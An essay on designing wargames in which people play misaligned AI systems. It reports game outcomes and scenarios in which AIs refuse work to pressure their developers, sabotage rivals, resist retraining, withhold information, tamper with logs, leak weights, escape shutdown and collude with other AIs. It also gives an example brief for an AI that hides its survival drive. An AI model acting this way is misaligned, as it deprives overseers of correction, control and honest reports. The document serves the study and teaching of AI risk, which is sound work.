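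In a third game, the Trump administration and its allies had taken over the leading American company. The American AI refused to keep making models more capable until people it trusted were in charge, even though the race with China was still under way. It was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the meantime. A participant who appears to be describing the same game says the AI was aligned with its spec, including the goal of a flourishing human future, and did not trust the company's new leaders to share that goal. The participant thought the game was unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values. Besides the spec, it had only a short-sighted habit of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its trainers score its work.

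It is hard to say how aligned an AI is if it follows its spec but still tells its company who should run it. A real model's developers would probably call such an AI misaligned, whatever they thought of the administration, because they intend their models to accept correction. An AI player whose brief is to "follow the spec" may give more weight to the spec's principles or to its rules about obedience, and here the player chose the principles.

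In all three games, the AI's power came mainly from its ability to withhold work. The humans were in a race and depended on the AI to do their research, so it could halt their progress by doing nothing. A writer scripting a rogue AI in advance would be more likely to think of attacks than of refusing to work. The agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency, for example, have no assigned tasks to refuse.

### Exercises without an AI player

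Other exercises from 2025 and 2026 put the AI in the background. One of them began as a copy of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* exercise. Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on the welfare of all sentient beings, including animals, ran that exercise once unchanged to learn its mechanics. It then wrote its own scenario about animal welfare and ran it at a conference. After further changes, it held a three-hour, four-round version in Warsaw in September 2025.

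Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media. The list of roles does not include an AI. The game opened in January 2029, and after the second round the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

The announcement took away some of the players' power. Campaigners had organised a strike by vegan employees at a large AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and it worked briefly. Once AGI arrived, the company could replace the strikers, and the American government ordered it to dismiss them. The AI that replaced them had no say, whereas an AI player might have refused to do their work, as the American AI did in the game with the change of leadership. The strike might then have gone differently.

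Each run of the animal-welfare game ended with the United States and China heading towards war and animal welfare pushed aside. Sentient Futures would now require players to devote more of their actions to animal welfare and fewer to the AI race. It also cautions that the game was only as good as the participants' ability to see things as their characters would. This is hard for someone playing a meat company, and harder for someone playing an AI.

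Government officials have mostly taken part in a different kind of exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Each used RAND's "Day After" method and had 15 to 20 officials play Cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. The organisers wanted them to engage with the risks in practical terms.

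Other exercises are much larger games, known as megagames. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* recommends one, The Endgame, as a way for the public to watch an AI shift the balance of power while they play.

The table compares four exercises on when a powerful AI arrives and who controls it.

| Exercise | Participants | Length | When the powerful AI arrives | Who decides what it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
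| AI Futures Project | 8–14 | About four hours | Before play begins, and it improves each round | A player with randomly drawn goals |
| Sentient Futures, Warsaw | 19 | Three hours | After the second of four rounds | No AI role listed |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 10–16 | Two hours | Before play begins, though participants learn this only in the second turn | The script |
| *Intelligence Rising* | Usually four teams | About four hours | Late, if a team completes the research | Dice and the facilitator |

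An AI player has nothing to do until the AI in the game is capable. The AI Futures Project starts its game in April 2027, with a superhuman coder already at work, so its AI player has something to bargain with from the first round. In *Intelligence Rising*, an AI player would spend most of the session waiting for the AI to become capable.

### What remains unpublished

The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published its rules, and a commenter on the online post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team to release them. Sentient Futures has shared the materials for its own version and invited others to use them. A new organiser can learn the general mechanics from these, but that version lists no AI role. The parts that matter most for an AI player still seem to be private: the full list of goals and the odds of drawing each, how many actions the AI gets each round, its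 access to other players' messages, and how the umpire rules on its plans.

There also seems to be no public record of results across all the games. Someone who had heard several of the stories asked online whether anyone had collected them. Without such a record, nobody outside the project can tell how often misaligned AIs win, or whether AI players have refused to build a successor often or only once.

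Participants can fill only some of the gap. The participant who described Plan A and "Optimal China" did not reveal their own role or the other participants' names, citing the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who was there or who said it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the account of the AI's motives comes from the AI player or from another participant who was guessing.

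## What should the AI player be told about its goals?

The AI Futures Project's list of goals is still private, so other organisers have to write their own. The quickest brief is "you are evil" or "take over the world", which is enough to start a game but won't help the player much after the first turn.

Telling the player to "take over the world" fixes the outcome and leaves only the route to work out. It also settles few of the choices that come up in play. Suppose the president offers to leave the AI running for ten years under close supervision. An AI that wants to rule for its own sake would refuse or pretend to accept, but one that wants power only because it expects its developers to delete it might take the offer and keep its word. Telling the player "you are evil" is even less useful, because it is a judgment of the AI that leaves out what the AI wants.

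A win condition has a similar defect. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers giving every faction its own victory conditions, with everyone else losing if the AI meets its own. Board games often work this way, but the rule excludes an AI whose success would be good for people. The paper's alternative is to have no win conditions, which seems more scientific but less satisfying to play. Ranked goals are a reasonable compromise, because they give the player something to aim for without requiring anyone to lose.

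The same designer had watched a test of The Endgame in which three people played a faction called "The AI". Some playtesters could not tell whether the faction was a sentient superintelligence or a group of humans abusing powerful AI models. A brief should therefore start by saying what the player represents.

### The parts of a usable brief

*AGI development role playing game* describes a home-made game, modelled on *Intelligence Rising*, that gives each group secret goals, resources and weaknesses. That is probably enough for someone playing China, who already has some idea of how a government ranks its interests, but the designer has to tell the AI player how the AI ranks its own.

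Adler's character put its own preservation above humanity's good, and from that one line he knew what to do whenever the two clashed. But a strict ranking leads to absurd play if the player takes it literally. An AI that always puts survival first would black out a city to cut its risk of shutdown from 2% to 1%. The brief should therefore also state roughly how much of one goal the AI would give up for another. With a line like "You would accept a one-in-ten risk of shutdown to prevent many deaths", a player can decide most cases in a few seconds.

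The AI player's brief should include some things the AI won't do, whatever it would gain. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, separates goals from principles. Goals are mainly about consequences, such as world peace or a colony on Mars. Principles are about other features of an action, such as whether it is honest or keeps a promise. An AI with only the goal of world peace might break a treaty to get it, while an AI that also keeps promises would not. Such limits also help the human players. If the AI never tells a direct lie, and the humans have some way of discovering this, it is worth asking it a direct question.

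An AI's beliefs can matter as much as its goals. The AI players who refused to build successors did so because they thought they could not control those successors, and a more confident AI with the same goals might have built them. The designer should decide whether the AI thinks its goals match what its developers intended, and what it expects the developers to do if they discover a mismatch. A misaligned AI that believes it is aligned has no reason to hide its goals, so its player can answer questions about loyalty sincerely.

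The brief should also state how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to spend two turns winning a minister's trust. One that cares about the next 50 years may behave perfectly for a whole four-hour session, which is plausible but dull for everyone else. A designer who wants the longer view needs to give the AI a reason to act during the session, such as a plan to replace it in the fourth turn.

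The AI may deceive every character in the game, but its player must not deceive the umpire. Each turn, the player should write down what the AI is trying to achieve, what it believes and which of its statements are false. The umpire cannot rule fairly on a plan they have misunderstood, and later readers will struggle to work out the AI's motives from its conduct alone.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* illustrates the difficulty with an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which the AI went "conspicuously rogue" and the humans responded by unplugging servers around the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre them. The account doesn't explain why the AI gave them such a clear warning. The person playing the AI may have blundered, or the AI may have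 expected to survive the shutdown and had no reason to hide.

### Six kinds of goal

Kokotajlo's forecast concerns Agent-3, an AI in *AI 2027* that does the work of human research engineers. The company runs 200,000 copies of it. He and his co-authors say they are extremely uncertain about its goals, but three of them, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, guessed how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in a true account of its behaviour.

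| What shapes the AI's behaviour | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The goals its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies for reward, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
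| A mixture that switches with circumstances | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| A mixture that weighs goals against one another | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal can be prominent at once. Leaving out the two rows on mixtures, each forecaster's guesses for the six kinds of goal total 250% or 260%, so each expected an AI to have about two and a half kinds on average. If the AI player draws one of six cards, each with a single pure goal, they will represent an AI that none of the three forecasters thought typical. Rolling separately for each kind of goal and combining the results would be closer to the forecasters' view.

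The guesses date from April 2025, and the three disagreed widely on some rows, so a designer should not treat the numbers as measured odds.

### Following a model spec

The designer can take a ready-made order of priorities from a developer's spec. OpenAI (2025) explains in its spec that its overarching goals are too broad to dictate what a model should do when they conflict, so it ranks instructions by level of authority in a "chain of command". The model should obey users and developers (businesses that build products on the model), except where an instruction falls into certain categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user.

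The AI in the "Optimal China" game ranked the spec's principles above its system prompt. An AI with this brief is likely to be cooperative and rather legalistic, so the humans compete over who has authority to instruct it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, notes that whoever held the top level could change the other rules. In a game using that version, a player who took over the company could rewrite the AI's priorities as well as its orders.

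One reader of the "Optimal China" account expected future AIs to take most of their goals from the prompt, with the spec serving mainly as limits. If that is right, a player told only to "follow the spec" knows what the AI must not do but has little to pursue until someone writes a prompt. The designer can write it or let the company's players do so, which gives them a decision they may later regret.

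A spec can also contain promises by the company. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* includes among its examples a commitment never to use system messages to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Suppose the player acting as chief executive orders a system message that slants the AI's answers about an election. The AI player needs to know whether the broken promise is grounds for disobeying the company.

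Specs also change, and the levels in the earlier version (platform, developers, users, guidelines and untrusted text) do not match UCSF's list. An organiser should name the version and print a page of extracts, since few players will absorb a long document at the start of a session.

An AI might instead follow what its developers intended, even where they wrote something different. Kokotajlo points out that hundreds of employees would work on such a project and their intentions would differ. When the chief executive and the head of safety disagree, the AI's player has to decide whose intentions count.

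Of the six kinds, Kokotajlo gave his highest figure, 70%, to an AI that follows a distorted version of the spec or of its developers' intentions. Suppose the developers write "Always be honest", but training rewards the AI for finishing tasks and for high ratings. It may learn a looser idea of honesty that allows true but misleading statements. The player can then quote the spec to defend almost everything the AI does, and the AI will believe the defence. This brief is good for teaching because the other players can argue with the AI about what the spec's words mean.

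### Seeking reward or approval

In training, a developer's software scores an AI's attempts at a task and adjusts the AI towards whatever scored well. The AI might therefore come to want the score. The main argument for this, which Kokotajlo gives, is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower, and training will then push it towards caring about the score. He also gives several objections, including that these cases may be too rare in training to have much effect, and that most people are not obsessed with the reward signals in their own brains.

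The Treacherous Turn, a role-playing game in which players jointly act as a misaligned AI, starts with a goal of this kind. According to *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, the AI in the introductory scenario has learned to play games and is now in an unfamiliar one, where its score depends on expressions of human happiness. Players can raise the score by making people happy or by making them look happy. The game's website describes the scenario as lighthearted and says that it rewards "outlandish plans". That makes it an enjoyable way to learn the idea, but players' plans are poor evidence of how a reward-seeking AI would act.

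For a more serious game, the brief should distinguish between wanting the reward and wanting to do whatever training would have rewarded. If an AI that wants the reward gains access to the software that scores it, it gives itself full marks and then has a reason to stop anyone correcting the score, whereas the other kind of AI carries on with its tasks as though someone were still marking them.

Human players have a fair chance of catching an AI that wants reward by setting a honeypot, a trap in which the AI really would earn a high score for plainly violating its spec. An AI that wants approval is easier to work with at first. It tells the president that the project is ahead of China and tells the head of safety that it would welcome a pause, then gets into trouble when the two compare what it told them.

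### Self-preservation and power

Survival, money and influence help with almost any other aim, so researchers call them instrumentally convergent goals. Kokotajlo describes how an AI might come to want such things for their own sake. At first it gathers resources because they help it be a good assistant. Working through that reasoning every time takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and the AI keeps gathering resources without the original reason.

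One piece of evidence that AIs pick up substitutes for their intended goals comes from an experiment with a tiny neural network. Researchers trained it to find cheese in small mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand area. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it and headed for the top right. Kokotajlo calls this a toy example, and it is very different from an AI that plots to keep its servers. But it illustrates why the developers in a game might have seen nothing wrong during training.

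A brief about self-preservation has to specify what the AI counts as itself. An AI that cares about its present weights will resist retraining. One that counts its successors as itself may help to build them, and one that cares only about its running copies may not mind what happens to the stored weights. The definition also affects what the humans can offer, since a promise to keep the weights in a vault for a century would matter a great deal to the first AI but not at all to the third.

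Playing an AI that seeks power within ethical limits, like the one in "Optimal China", takes more patience. The AI is likely to seek posts as an adviser, make itself useful to both sides of a dispute, and accept authority when someone offers it. The limits need exact wording, because "Do not harm people" leaves it unclear whether the AI may ruin a politician's career with true information.

*AI 2027* gives the AI Agent-4 convergent goals. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland recalls that the team put the chance of that outcome at perhaps 10% or 20%. They chose it because the story needed something specific. A game also needs a specific goal, but organisers can run it again with a different one.

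One reader of *AI 2027* found a gap in that choice. The reader asked why the AIs killed everyone when they could have just taken control, given that Agent-4 has confused drives it still needs to think through, and that the world its successor finally builds contains something vaguely human-shaped. A line in a brief saying how much the AI cares whether people survive would settle the question before play. Even a slight preference could be enough to keep people alive if the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

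The forecast's catch-all category includes the possibility that AIs partly play the character their training data has led them to expect, and that data includes a lot of science fiction. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking made it more inclined to hack its rewards. If AIs do behave this way, a player who falls back on film villains might be closer to the truth than one who reasons carefully from a list of goals, which would count in favor of the "you are evil" brief. The effect would have to survive later training, and Kokotajlo leaves open whether it would.

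### Mixtures

All three forecasters gave at least an 80% probability to a mixture in which the AI pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Kokotajlo's example is an AI that believes it follows the spec faithfully but has persuaded itself that chasing reward is usually the best way to do so. It chases reward in 95% of cases and obeys the spec in the other 5%, where the spec plainly forbids something. He compares it to a person who thinks only about their career until they come across a child drowning in a pond.

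In the other kind of mixture, the AI weighs its goals against one another all the time, like a person who gives 10% of their income to charity. It will show a little of each goal in almost every turn, so a patient player can gradually work out what the goals are. An AI that switches between goals may behave well for three turns and then change completely, and a test will reveal this only if it recreates the circumstances that cause the switch.

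Switching between goals is also easier to play than weighing them. The designer has to write one condition, such as "if your developers plan to replace you", and state what changes when it holds. A player who weighs goals needs the trade-offs described earlier, and two players with the same card may still apply them differently.

### Who should know the goals?

The umpire has to know the AI's goals, but the human players usually should not. The people playing the AI company should know only what a company would: the spec they wrote, the results of their tests and whatever the AI has told them.

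Even the AI player may not need to know everything. Kokotajlo notes that an AI could reinterpret its goals without noticing. A designer could imitate this by putting the changed goals in a sealed envelope, which the player opens only when a stated condition is met. Until then, the player can truthfully deny any plan to resist replacement. But the player also cannot prepare for the change, so this method would be better suited to an AI that does not understand itself than to one that has been scheming from the start.

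Organisers should normally include some aligned goals among those the AI player might draw. Suppose they announce that half the possible goals are misaligned, and in the second turn the AI declines an audit. The other players think that a misaligned AI would decline 60% of the time and an aligned one 20%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this AI is misaligned rises from 50% to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If all the possible goals are misaligned, the chance is 100% both before and after the refusal, so the players have no reason to investigate. They also cannot make the serious mistake of shutting down an aligned AI.

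Including aligned AIs in the draw helps only if they behave differently from misaligned ones. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that aligned and misaligned superintelligences would both want to automate the economy quickly, the first to cure cancer sooner and the second to build industry that could run without people. A player who thinks the AI is 50% likely to be aligned should therefore keep that estimate after seeing it push for robot factories. Before the session, the designer needs to check that the goals in the draw would lead to different choices at some point while the humans can still respond.

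### Goals that change, and goals that are vague

A long game may span several generations of AI, and their goals may differ. *AI 2027* describes a new model early in training as having reflexes more than goals. In Kokotajlo's summary, training has left the AI with a heavily distorted version of the spec by the time of Agent-3. Further training distorts it more, and Agent-4 ends up with proxies and convergent goals. A designer could follow this sequence by changing one or two lines of the brief whenever the company trains a successor.

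Keeping the AI's goals the same throughout the game is simpler and lets the player carry out a long plan. Drawing new goals for each generation makes succession dangerous for the AI as well as for the humans, because the current AI cannot be sure that its replacement will share its goals. The player should know beforehand which rule applies, since it affects whether the AI would help train a successor.

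The humans may also try to change the AI's goals, usually by retraining the model after a bad test result. Kokotajlo lists several possible outcomes when training conflicts with what an AI wants. The goals may change, or the words may stay the same while their meaning shifts. The AI may learn to avoid thinking about the conflict, or come to believe something convenient. The goals may also stay the same while the model becomes more capable. An umpire could roll for the outcome in secret and tell the company only that the model now passes the test.

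When goals are vague, it is unclear how freely the player may interpret them. Kokotajlo considers an AI whose spec requires it to act in humanity's best interests, and which decides after some thought that humanity would be better off if AI research went more slowly. Its developers would probably treat this as a fault, and the time spent thinking would hurt its performance, so training would favour an AI that believed its present work was good for the world. A thoughtful human player who is given the same goal, but hasn't been through that training, may well have the AI go on strike. This would reflect the player's own ethics and leave out the training pressure that shaped the AI.

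Banning the player from interpreting the AI's goals would be unrealistic, because no spec covers every case. Instead, the player could choose a reading, write it down for the umpire before acting on it, and stick to it until training gives the AI a reason to change. If two readings seem equally natural, the designer might tell the player to take the one that would have let the AI finish more of its work.

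### An illustrative brief

The following brief, invented for illustration, makes the AI want both to preserve itself and to win approval. A separate sheet describes its powers.

> You are Meridian, an AI that does most of the research at an American company. Above all, you want to continue existing, and you count any model trained from your weights as yourself. After that, you want your developers to approve of your work. You would accept up to a one-in-ten risk of ceasing to exist to prevent many deaths, but no such risk for approval. You never kill anyone or help others to kill. You never tell your developers a direct lie, but you may leave things out. You believe you are mostly what your developers wanted, but you expect them to delete you if they learn how much you care about surviving. You plan about a year ahead. Each turn, you tell the umpire truthfully what you want, what you plan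 and what you are hiding. If a line of this brief is unclear, you choose a reading, tell the umpire and keep to it.

In the third turn, the company's players want to make Meridian more cautious. They propose retraining it for a month from its present weights and ask it to prepare the data. Meridian counts the retrained model as itself, so the plan does not threaten its first goal, and good work will win approval. It prepares the data carefully but does not tell the company how much it wants to survive, which might have been useful to know when choosing what to train.

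If the second sentence about existence is changed to "You count only your present weights as yourself," retraining means the end of Meridian, and approval is not worth that risk. Meridian cannot lie to its developers, but it can truthfully tell them that a Chinese rival is three weeks behind and that a month's delay would give up the lead. It recommends waiting until the next model is ready. The chief executive, already worried about the rival, agrees. This looks like sensible advice to the other players unless one of them asks Meridian directly whether it has another reason for wanting to wait.

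## Should the AI be one player, a team or several rivals?

The Meridian brief addresses its player as a single AI, but a company that relied on such a model for its research would run many copies of it. The same weights can run as thousands of copies at once, each with its own system prompt, so one copy may negotiate for a bank while another negotiates for the bank's customer. A game can therefore treat "the AI" as a single actor, a group of copies that work together, or many copies with little in common. The designer's choice determines how many people play the AI and whether AIs can quarrel or conspire.

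### How many AIs are there?

One reader of the "Optimal China" account thought the game had far too few AIs, even though copies of the same AI fought one another. This reader expected AIs to take most of their goals from their prompts. In that case, the world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, all equally intelligent because they share the same weights.

Someone involved in the game replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The copies in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same prompt, or a few variants designed to work together for the company. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly over 50% at one point. The five largest factions held roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so it was reasonable to model one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or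 give warnings but had little power.

The reader's argument works well for AIs that follow their prompts. It is weaker for misaligned AIs, because every copy shares any goal that training left in the weights. A million copies may work for a million customers and still all want to avoid replacement. Whether they would act as a bloc depends on whether they can find one another, and on which goal they follow when the shared one conflicts with their prompts. Nobody knows how a future system would resolve that conflict, so the brief has to specify how the AI in the game does.

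The reply has a different weakness. Its figures come from a game in which the organisers and players determined how much computing power each faction had, so the 90% cannot show how concentrated control of real AIs will be. A minor AI can also matter because of where it is. A single copy inside a hospital network could do great harm, and one that told a newspaper what the others were planning could end the plan.

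Together, the minor AIs may have had as much computing power as a typical major faction. If the largest faction had 50% of the total at a time when the top five had 90%, the other four averaged 10% each, and the minor AIs shared the remaining 10%.

A pause in AI development could make the minor AIs even more important. Suppose a treaty shuts down nine-tenths of the five largest factions' computing power, and the minor AIs escape inspection. The large factions fall from 90 units to nine, so the minor AIs' ten units are now more than half of the running total. A second reply about the game made a similar point. The general public had access to the most capable models for part of the game, and their AIs barely affected the outcome, but they could have had a larger effect if there had been a pause.

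One to four factions is a fair approximation for a game about a race between large companies, but a poor one for a game about a pause or about models that anyone can download. In both cases, the designer should count goals instead of copies. Two groups of copies need separate players if their goals differ and they can act on the difference before the game ends. The umpire can play the rest, as umpires already do with the press and the markets.

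### Three players called "The AI"

In The Endgame, D. Scott Phoenix's game for about 40 players, a team of three played the AI. At a playtest in Berkeley, other teams represented OpenAI, Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, investors and the public. Over three rounds, the teams made deals and announced actions, and the game master decided what happened. Teams had no budgets, so a company could release a new model just by announcing it, as long as the release fit its character's motives and the game master allowed it. Phoenix kept the rules simple because he needed to teach them quickly.

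Some playtesters could not tell whether "The AI" was an autonomous system or people misusing one, which matters because the two call for different responses. Police can arrest hackers, who might also accept a ransom. An autonomous AI might have copies in ten countries, which would make it harder to stop, but it might accept a guarantee that its developers will not delete it.

Real officials could face the same uncertainty, and a game can use it well, as RAND's Robot Insurgency does in its first turn. But this works only if the people running the game know the answer. In The Endgame, the playtesters seem to have been unsure what the team was supposed to represent, and they could not have found that out by investigating within the game.

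A game designer who took part suggests leaving human misuse of AI to the players who represent the public. That would help, but the AI team's brief also needs to specify whether the team is one AI or several, how many copies are running, who can instruct them, and whether they share what they learn. Organisers could tell the other players just one line, such as "This team represents one AI model and all its copies," or withhold it until the debrief if they want to keep the AI's existence secret.

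The same designer objected that Phoenix's teams treated very different actors as uniform modules. Three people playing a government can be a president, a defence secretary and a chief of staff, and their arguments are part of what the game represents, whereas players who are all copies of one model have no ranks and no obvious reason to argue.

The AI players may also have little to do at first. The designer thought it unrealistic for an autonomous superintelligence to be running already in early 2027, and suggested that they might begin as spectators. But The Endgame had already lost its European Union team, apparently because its players had too little to do. An organiser who has three people play the AI should set the scenario's starting date late enough to give them something to do.

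### Four ways to fill the seats

The costs in the table are rough estimates for a game of about a dozen people.

| Arrangement | People playing AIs | Umpire's work each turn |
|---|---|---|
| One player | One | Reads one set of orders |
| A team that must agree | Three or more | Reads one set of orders, after waiting for the team to settle on it |
| Separate American and Chinese AIs | Two or more | Reads two sets of orders, keeps each AI's secrets from the other, and rules on whether they can talk |
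| Copies that cannot communicate | Two or more, in separate rooms | Runs two rooms on the same clock, preferably with a second umpire |

Adler played his AI alone. A single player suits an AI whose copies share their goals and memories, because such an AI has one plan and sticks to it. The main distortion is that the player can hold only one conversation at a time, while a real model could advise the president and the head of the company in the same minute. One person can also play several AIs, as the AI player in "Optimal China" did, but that person knows all the AIs' secrets, so the AIs can't deceive each other.

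A team can talk to several people at once, and its members bring more ideas than one person would. In *The Treacherous Turn* (2023), everyone except the umpire is on the team, and the core rules take four chapters to explain how the players portray the AI together and how the umpire portrays the world around it. The bookkeeping is heavy enough that the game has its own web tool. According to *The Treacherous Turn is finished*, players use it to share notes, schemes and a record of the AI's upgrades, while the umpire uses it to track time, do the arithmetic and roll dice.

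A team playing the AI has to agree on what it does. Copies with the same weights and information would presumably reach the same conclusion most of the time, whereas three people compromise or follow whoever sounds most confident. If one of them finds a plan distasteful and talks the others out of it, the AI will look cautious in the record even though the brief described a ruthless one. Giving one member the final say reduces this problem, but the other two may then lose interest. In a game for 12, the two extra players also take up seats that could have gone to another government or company.

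A game with separate American and Chinese AIs, unlike one with a single AI, can show that AIs with different owners may have different goals. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams often reach radically transformative AI at about the same time, and American and Chinese companies tend to side with their own governments. Nobody plays the AIs in that game, so it offers no evidence that the AIs would split along the same lines. A player with a "Chinese AI" name card may act patriotic without thinking, even though the AI in the brief cares about neither country. Giving the two AIs equal seats can also make them look equally powerful when one has far more computing power.

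In the AI Futures Project's standard opening, China's AI is a stolen copy of the American one. If two people played these AIs, their characters should start with the same goals, because they have the same weights, and differ only as each country trains its copy further. The umpire's work grows quickly as more AIs are added. Two AIs can form one secret partnership, while four can form six different pairs, and the umpire must rule each time on whether the humans notice.

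In *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, Kokotajlo proposes a way to represent copies of the AI that cannot communicate. The umpire takes some of the players to another room, and each group represents one copy, or several copies that are still in contact. This is a good way to show what happens when a company isolates a copy to question it, and the copy has to decide whether to lie without knowing what the others have said.

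Here the distortion favours the human side. Identical copies could probably predict one another well, because each could work out what it would do in the other's position. Two players who met that morning will guess wrong much more often, so the company will catch them in contradictions that real copies might avoid. To compensate, the umpire can give the AI players ten minutes before they separate to agree on general principles, which stand in for the copies' shared training. If they agree on a detailed plan instead, there is little point in separating them.

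For most four-hour games, one person should play the leading AI and the umpire should handle the other AIs. A second AI player is worth adding when organisers want to learn about relations between AIs.

### What rivalry and bargaining add

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a written scenario about such relations. At the start of 2027, two American companies are only a month behind the leader, OpenBrain. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is misaligned and expects its developers to find out. Agent-4 handles much of the company's security and uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. China's leading model, Deep-1, which is also misaligned, secretly starts a few copies of Agent-4, hears about the threat of shutdown, and decides to cooperate.

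The scenario compares their arrangement to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work together throughout the Chinese company, so that neither can seize power without the other. A single AI player would have to negotiate with themselves to act this out. With two players, the one playing Deep-1 would have to decide whether to believe a stranger's story, and might report the stranger to the Chinese government.

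One AI can also give evidence against a rival. In the scenario, the White House has Agent-4 and an aligned American model, Elara-3, test each other, using isolated copies so that they cannot collude. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its developers. But Agent-4 has already tampered with its own logs, and it points to the most suspicious parts of Elara-3's. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president still orders Agent-4's shutdown. Players would have to decide which of two AIs to believe when each accuses the other and the dishonest one may well argue more persuasively.

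Agent-4 escapes, and over a dozen countries start using it. By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved Deep-1, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone if it will split the rest of the universe with them. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The three AIs then design a fourth to enforce the deal.

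The story is weak evidence that real AIs would bargain like this. One author, with advice from Kokotajlo and Lifland, chose what all the AIs did, much as a single player would. He acknowledges that Agent-4 and Deep-1 would each have done best to cooperate while that was useful and betray the other once it could win alone. He also says he followed the version in which the final deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. Two players with private briefs would test the merger more rigorously than an author can.

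Kokotajlo admits that he had not previously thought carefully about how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in these circumstances. He found months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes the idea seriously because such things happen quite often in the project's exercises. His remark suggests that players do reach sweeping agreements, but not how often the AI players had a part in them.

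Whether AI players can bargain at all depends on how they win. The other game in Kokotajlo's *Two AI risk related game design ideas* is a version of the strategy video game StarCraft for two to six people, in which anyone who builds a supercomputer brings in a more skilled player, who may secretly be unaligned. The newcomer at first controls only the supercomputer and is out of the game if it is destroyed. The newcomer's creator can lend it troops and threaten to destroy the supercomputer if it disobeys, while the creator's enemies can offer it the means to break free. This neatly models how one side's AI might change sides. But an unaligned newcomer wins only if everyone else loses, so two unaligned newcomers could never keep a bargain to the end.

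To have a real chance of a deal, AI players therefore need goals that they can satisfy with a share of something. They also need a way to trust each other. Two AIs might inspect each other's weights or build an enforcer, as they do in the scenario, but two human players can only give their word. If the umpire allows nothing similar, the AI players may betray each other for reasons that wouldn't apply to AIs.

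## How can a person play something faster and cleverer than any human?

A second or third AI player adds perspectives, but each still thinks at a human's pace and with human judgement. Adler expected the AI he played to "pretty quickly become smarter than plain old Steven Adler". He may have been a fair match for it in the first round, but by the last he was playing something that could probably have found the flaws in his plans in seconds.

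Military wargame designers have the same problem. They can represent better equipment easily, but it is much less clear which number to change when one side gets smarter. Breaking Defense's *Simulating a Super Brain* (2019) contrasts this problem with that of representing the aircraft carrier, which the Naval War College gamed in the 1930s. To add carriers to a wargame, a designer adds pieces to the board and a rule for how far the planes fly and how often they destroy their targets. Faster ships and tougher tanks are no harder to add.

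A misaligned AI is hard to play partly because "smarter" covers several advantages. An AI may think faster than a person, judge better which plans will work, or run as many copies at once. Kokotajlo's proposal for a role-playing game, in which the players are the AI and the umpire plays everyone else, has a mechanic for each advantage. The players can pause the game to think, spend tokens to undo a move, and split up into different rooms. All three mechanics need some adjustment when a dozen other people are playing the humans.

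### Speed

In Kokotajlo's game, the players may stop the clock whenever they like, talk as long as they want and question the umpire about the world. The game tracks how fast the AI runs. A fast enough AI can do a year's research and design a 3D-printable gun while almost no time passes for the humans. A reader of the proposal noted that GURPS, a general-purpose set of role-playing rules, already covers minds without bodies and characters with an enhanced sense of time.

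If an AI thinks 50 times faster than a person and a round represents three months, the AI has 150 months, or 12.5 years, to think in that round. If the round lasts 30 minutes, each minute represents five months of thought for the AI and about three days for the president. Pausing the game for an extra hour gives the AI player 90 minutes, but each minute still represents about seven weeks of the AI's thought.

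Organisers can't give the AI player an extra hour while 11 other people wait, but they can send the brief a week early or let the AI player plan while the other players negotiate. Playtests of The Treacherous Turn, a role-playing game about a misaligned AI, ran for three to four hours, with a follow-up session a week later. Returning players therefore had a week to plan while no time passed in the game.

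The umpire also has to decide what 12.5 years of thinking can achieve. That is enough to read every line of a company's code or draft a thousand versions of a speech, but a laboratory test that takes a month still takes a month. A plan might need ten years of thought and two months of waiting for results. At 50 times human speed, the thinking takes about 2.4 months, so the plan takes 4.4 months and finishes after the round ends. At 500 times human speed, the thinking takes about a week, but the plan still takes more than two months. An umpire who checks how much of each plan is waiting will therefore let a very fast AI achieve less than its thinking speed alone suggests.

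### Judgement

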